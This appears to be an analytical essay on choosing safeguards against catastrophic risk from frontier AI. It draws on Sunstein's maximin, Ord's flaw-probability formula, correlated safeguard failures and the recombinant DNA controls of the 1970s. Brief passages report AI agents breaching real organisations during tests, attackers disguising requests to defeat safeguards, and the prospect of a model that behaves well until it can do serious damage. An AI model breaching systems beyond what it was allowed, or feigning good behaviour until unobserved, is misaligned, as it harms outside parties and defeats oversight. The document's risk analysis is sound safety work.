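A team can often compare two controls for the same catastrophe without putting a value on the loss. If two safeguards each cost $100 million, and one lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 10,000 and the other by 2 in 10,000, the first is better whatever the loss. The size of the loss matters when the team decides how much to spend in total. So the lack of an upper bound on the loss is a bigger problem for a cost-benefit screen than for comparing shortlisted controls, as long as people can roughly agree on how well each control works.

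### Precaution against the worst case

Regulators often can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, even when they can describe them. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers it in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. One response is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case costs little. He builds on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who added that the threat has to be realistic. Someone who can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar should pay it. The choice is harder when precaution is expensive.

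Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A precaution may have its own terrible worst case. For example, if a ban on powerful AI prevented researchers from finding a treatment for a deadly pandemic, imposing the ban and forgoing it could both end in catastrophe, and maximin would give no clear answer.

Maximin also works badly when there are many hazards. Suppose a government has $100 billion to spend and faces 20 possible catastrophes, each of which would cost $50 billion to eliminate. Under maximin, it should eliminate all 20. It can afford only two, and would then have no money left for hazards that are less extreme but almost certain to kill people.

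Regulators can sometimes avoid the problem with *break-even analysis*. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting anywhere in that range, so regulators don't need to know the probabilities. But if the costs and the benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, regulators can't use this analysis to decide whether to ban it. Break-even analysis is therefore more likely to support a cheap safeguard for an AI model than to show whether anyone should build it.

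Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people's choices imply probabilities even when they don't state any. Sunstein replies that his dogs also make choices about risk, and that a probability inferred from a choice may have no basis in evidence. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually give a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. With such a range, they can use most of the methods in the earlier sections.

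He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some prove unnecessary. This supports starting from a cautious estimate, but gives less support to keeping the strongest control on the list regardless of cost.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very low estimate of risk has a different problem. Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of a disaster is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. As Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*, this is only the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

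P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The real risk is about 100 times the calculated one, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculation more cautious wouldn't help much, because an analyst can choose the most extreme value for every input and still use the wrong theory.

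If the expert spends another year lowering the calculated figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total falls by only 1 per cent. A second, independent argument would reduce the total far more. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the contribution from flaws would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, provided disaster was no more likely when both arguments were wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even careful experts can miss something important. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

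The main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Analysts put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. They estimated how much strange matter cosmic rays would make when they collided in space, reasoned that newly forming stars would absorb it, and used the rate at which stars explode to put a limit on the danger. The argument had around 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere.

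The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. People can only find themselves in a place where their own planet and star have survived, so that survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The researchers corrected for this and got an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the original limit. The episode is good evidence that experts overlook flaws, but it also shows that a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean the danger is greater.

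The least certain number is the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. If that chance is also 10⁻⁹, a flaw in the argument does not increase the risk. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the chance was for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start when they wrote. They thought its safety report should not be the last word. The collider has since run without harm, but that was likely under any of these estimates.

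The argument applies only where someone can describe a plausible route to harm. Critics worried that it would prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

Some probability estimates are too low to be useful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one in a billion chance of error, combined with a one in a billion chance of disaster if there is an error, would add 10⁻¹⁸ to the risk, far more than the original estimate.

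*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the worry about tiny probabilities by saying that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A small chance of error in the analysis makes little difference to an estimate that is already 10 per cent. These larger estimates rest on expert judgement and may also be far too high or too low. The formula matters most when a developer claims that a model is extremely safe.

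### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually rely on several safeguards, and how much each one adds depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose a model has three safeguards, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures have a single shared cause, such as a way of disguising requests that gets past all three. That cause makes all three fail together 5 per cent of the time. The remaining failures are independent and rarely coincide, so the total chance that all three fail is about 5 per cent, or 50 times as high as before.

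| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with half of each one's failures from a shared cause | 5.0% |
| Four of the same kind, with the same shared cause | 5.0% |
| The three with a shared cause, plus a weaker one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons | 1.5% |

Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely reduces the risk, but adding a much weaker one that fails for different reasons cuts it by more than two-thirds. A team that screened safeguards one at a time would probably reject the weaker one because it fails three times as often as the others.

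Nobody knows in advance how often the safeguards will fail together, and testing each one separately won't reveal it. Developers have to attack the whole set at once and record which safeguards fail together. To show with 95 per cent confidence that joint failures occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of attacks, a developer needs about 3,000 independent tests without a joint failure. An untested claim that three safeguards are independent should therefore carry little weight.

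### Hazards that change while people study them

AI models may improve before a study of them is finished, as in the biology trial. Suppose a hazard doubles every six months and a study takes a year. By the time the results come out, the hazard is four times as large as when the researchers measured it.

A developer could allow for this by multiplying the result by four, but only if the trend is steady. It could also ask a question whose answer goes out of date more slowly, such as which of two safeguards works better. That answer may still hold next year, even if neither safeguard is enough by then.

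Testing has its own dangers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Trying to measure the hazard can therefore harm people outside the companies.

Testing can still be justified, but its cost should include the expected harm. Suppose a test costs $1 million, would provide information worth $20 million, and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the developer shouldn't run the test. If better isolation lowers the chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected damage falls to $5 million and the test is worthwhile.

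A hazard that involves people can also adapt to the control, because attackers, unlike solvent vapour, look for gaps in safeguards. If a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 different attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public contest produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent AI models from seven companies. It also reports that attackers can often recover abilities that developers had tried to remove from a finished model.

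A safeguard's measured success rate is therefore best treated as a measure of how well it works against today's attackers. Developers can update safeguards as attacks change, or limit what a successful attacker gains, as a chemical plant does when it stores less of a toxic liquid. Both responses require continuing work, and neither restores the original condition.

The last condition, a chance to correct mistakes, fails for human extinction, but it may hold for the steps that lead there. A developer that gives a model to 100 users can withdraw it before giving it to a million. This works if problems appear at a small scale first, but it offers little protection against a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage.

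### Recombinant DNA as a historical test

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. There was no evidence of harm, but nobody could rule it out. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause in the experiments that worried them most. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could resume.

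They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued rules for the work it paid for. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one (P4), and three levels of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), each using bacteria less likely than the last to survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned some experiments, including work with genes for the most potent toxins.

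Researchers could sometimes exchange physical containment for biological containment, or the reverse. To copy random pieces of DNA from monkeys or people, they could use either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. NIH was in effect choosing combinations of two controls that failed in different ways, since a leaking air filter would not make the weakened bacteria stronger.

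The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Government scientists then put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened bacteria and exposed mice to them under the strictest containment. They reported in 1979 that the mice were far less likely to be infected this way than by the virus. NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this work.

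Recombinant DNA is probably the best historical case for staged selection with a new and possibly catastrophic technology. Scientists acted on a cautious estimate before they had data, found a way to test the hazard safely, and loosened the controls when the results came in. But this account has critics on both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause in some experiments, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. If he was right, the strict rules needlessly delayed useful research.

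The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that NIH relaxed the rules partly because scientists wanted to avoid legislation and industry was becoming interested. In her account, the reassuring evidence addressed only whether one laboratory strain could start an epidemic, but people treated it as an answer to much broader questions. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons off the agenda. Her criticism resembles Finkel's complaint that people refine the estimates they hope to lower. The absence of an epidemic since then doesn't settle the argument, because a small risk usually produces no disaster whether or not the rules were right.

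The conditions were also easier than they are for AI. Most of the early work depended on one funder, which could require the researchers it funded to follow its rules, although private companies were not bound by them. Bacteria don't try to defeat containment, and the hazard didn't grow much during the few years of testing. Several competing companies now build the most capable AI models, mainly with private money, so a pause like the one in 1974 would be harder to organise.

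### Decision methods for frontier AI

Ziosi and colleagues review the unsolved problems at each stage of managing risks from *frontier AI*, by which they mean systems that can do a wide range of tasks. They consider several ways to choose between options, including cost-benefit analysis, weighing several criteria, and the robust methods that planners use for climate risks and disasters. They find that the suitability of these methods for frontier AI is "largely untested".

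They are most critical of cost-benefit analysis, which they call "poorly suited" to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It has trouble with harms that are hard to quantify and with effects on public goods. They describe no comparable fault in multi-criteria or robust methods. These methods could still work well, but they are untested here, because the paper is a review that sets out research questions and contains no trial in which one method did better than another.

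Some difficulties arise before anyone compares options. US aviation regulators can say that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and reaching one shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to justify a particular safeguard, since the threshold isn't tied to a specific accident. They add that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for.

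Developers also tend to measure *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with some baseline, and they use different baselines. Some compare a new model with their previous one or with a competitor's. If each model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk after ten models is about 2.6 times the original, even though every model passed.

Another open question is how to add up different risks. If a company accepts a 1 per cent chance of each of four independent disasters, it accepts nearly a 4 per cent chance of at least one. Staged selection usually deals with one hazard at a time, so a team could choose an adequate control for each and still face an unacceptable total risk.

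Ziosi and colleagues are also cautious about *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has identified, so it may give false reassurance about rare and severe failures. Ord's formula leads to the same concern. Writing a safety case is still useful because reviewers can look for flaws in the argument, which they can't do if a company only says it is confident.

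### Changes that answer the objections

One change is to screen sets of controls, as Superfund does, and to keep some weak controls because they fail for different reasons from the strong ones. Ord and colleagues argue similarly that several independent arguments are more reliable than one. Kletz preferred to remove the hazard where possible, since added safety devices can all fail together, as at Bhopal. Ziosi and colleagues doubt how far AI developers can remove hazards through training data. Filtering the data seems able to keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but works less well on simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

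A team can also set a floor below which it won't accept a calculated probability. If reviewers think an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the floor is 10⁻⁷, however small the calculated figure. People will disagree about both numbers, but stating them is better than using a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as if the argument couldn't be wrong.

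Many catastrophic risks call for action before the risk estimates are fully refined. A developer can apply a strong safeguard at once and relax it later, as NIH did. If the safeguard costs $10 million a month and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth having during the study if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000 each month. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) supports a version of this for irreversible harm, with regulators paying for an "option" to prevent the harm later. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adds that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits are far off.

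Official advice has sometimes favored waiting. Until 2023, US guidance allowed agencies to defer a decision when they lacked data, though it also warned that delay has drawbacks. Early action is least controversial when the safeguard is cheap and easy to remove. It is harder to defend when the first safeguard creates a group that benefits from keeping it, because the safeguard may then stay just as strict even if the estimated risk falls.

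The list of options should include delaying a model, restricting it, or not releasing it. The AI equivalent of Superfund's no-action option is leaving a model unreleased, although this still carries some risk if the company uses the model internally. Ziosi and colleagues list delay and restriction among the ordinary choices. Under the EU's code, developers should add safeguards, halt deployment or recall a model if its risk remains unacceptable.

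Anthropic questions how much good a developer can do by delaying alone, because less careful competitors may carry on. Suppose a six-month delay costs $1 billion in lost benefits and lets a developer halve a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The delay prevents $5 billion in expected losses, so it is worthwhile. But if competitors release similar models in the meantime and the delay prevents only a tenth as much risk, that figure falls to $500 million, and the developer would do better to release the model with its existing safeguards. Developers cannot find out which case is closer to the truth by testing the model, because that depends on what other companies do.
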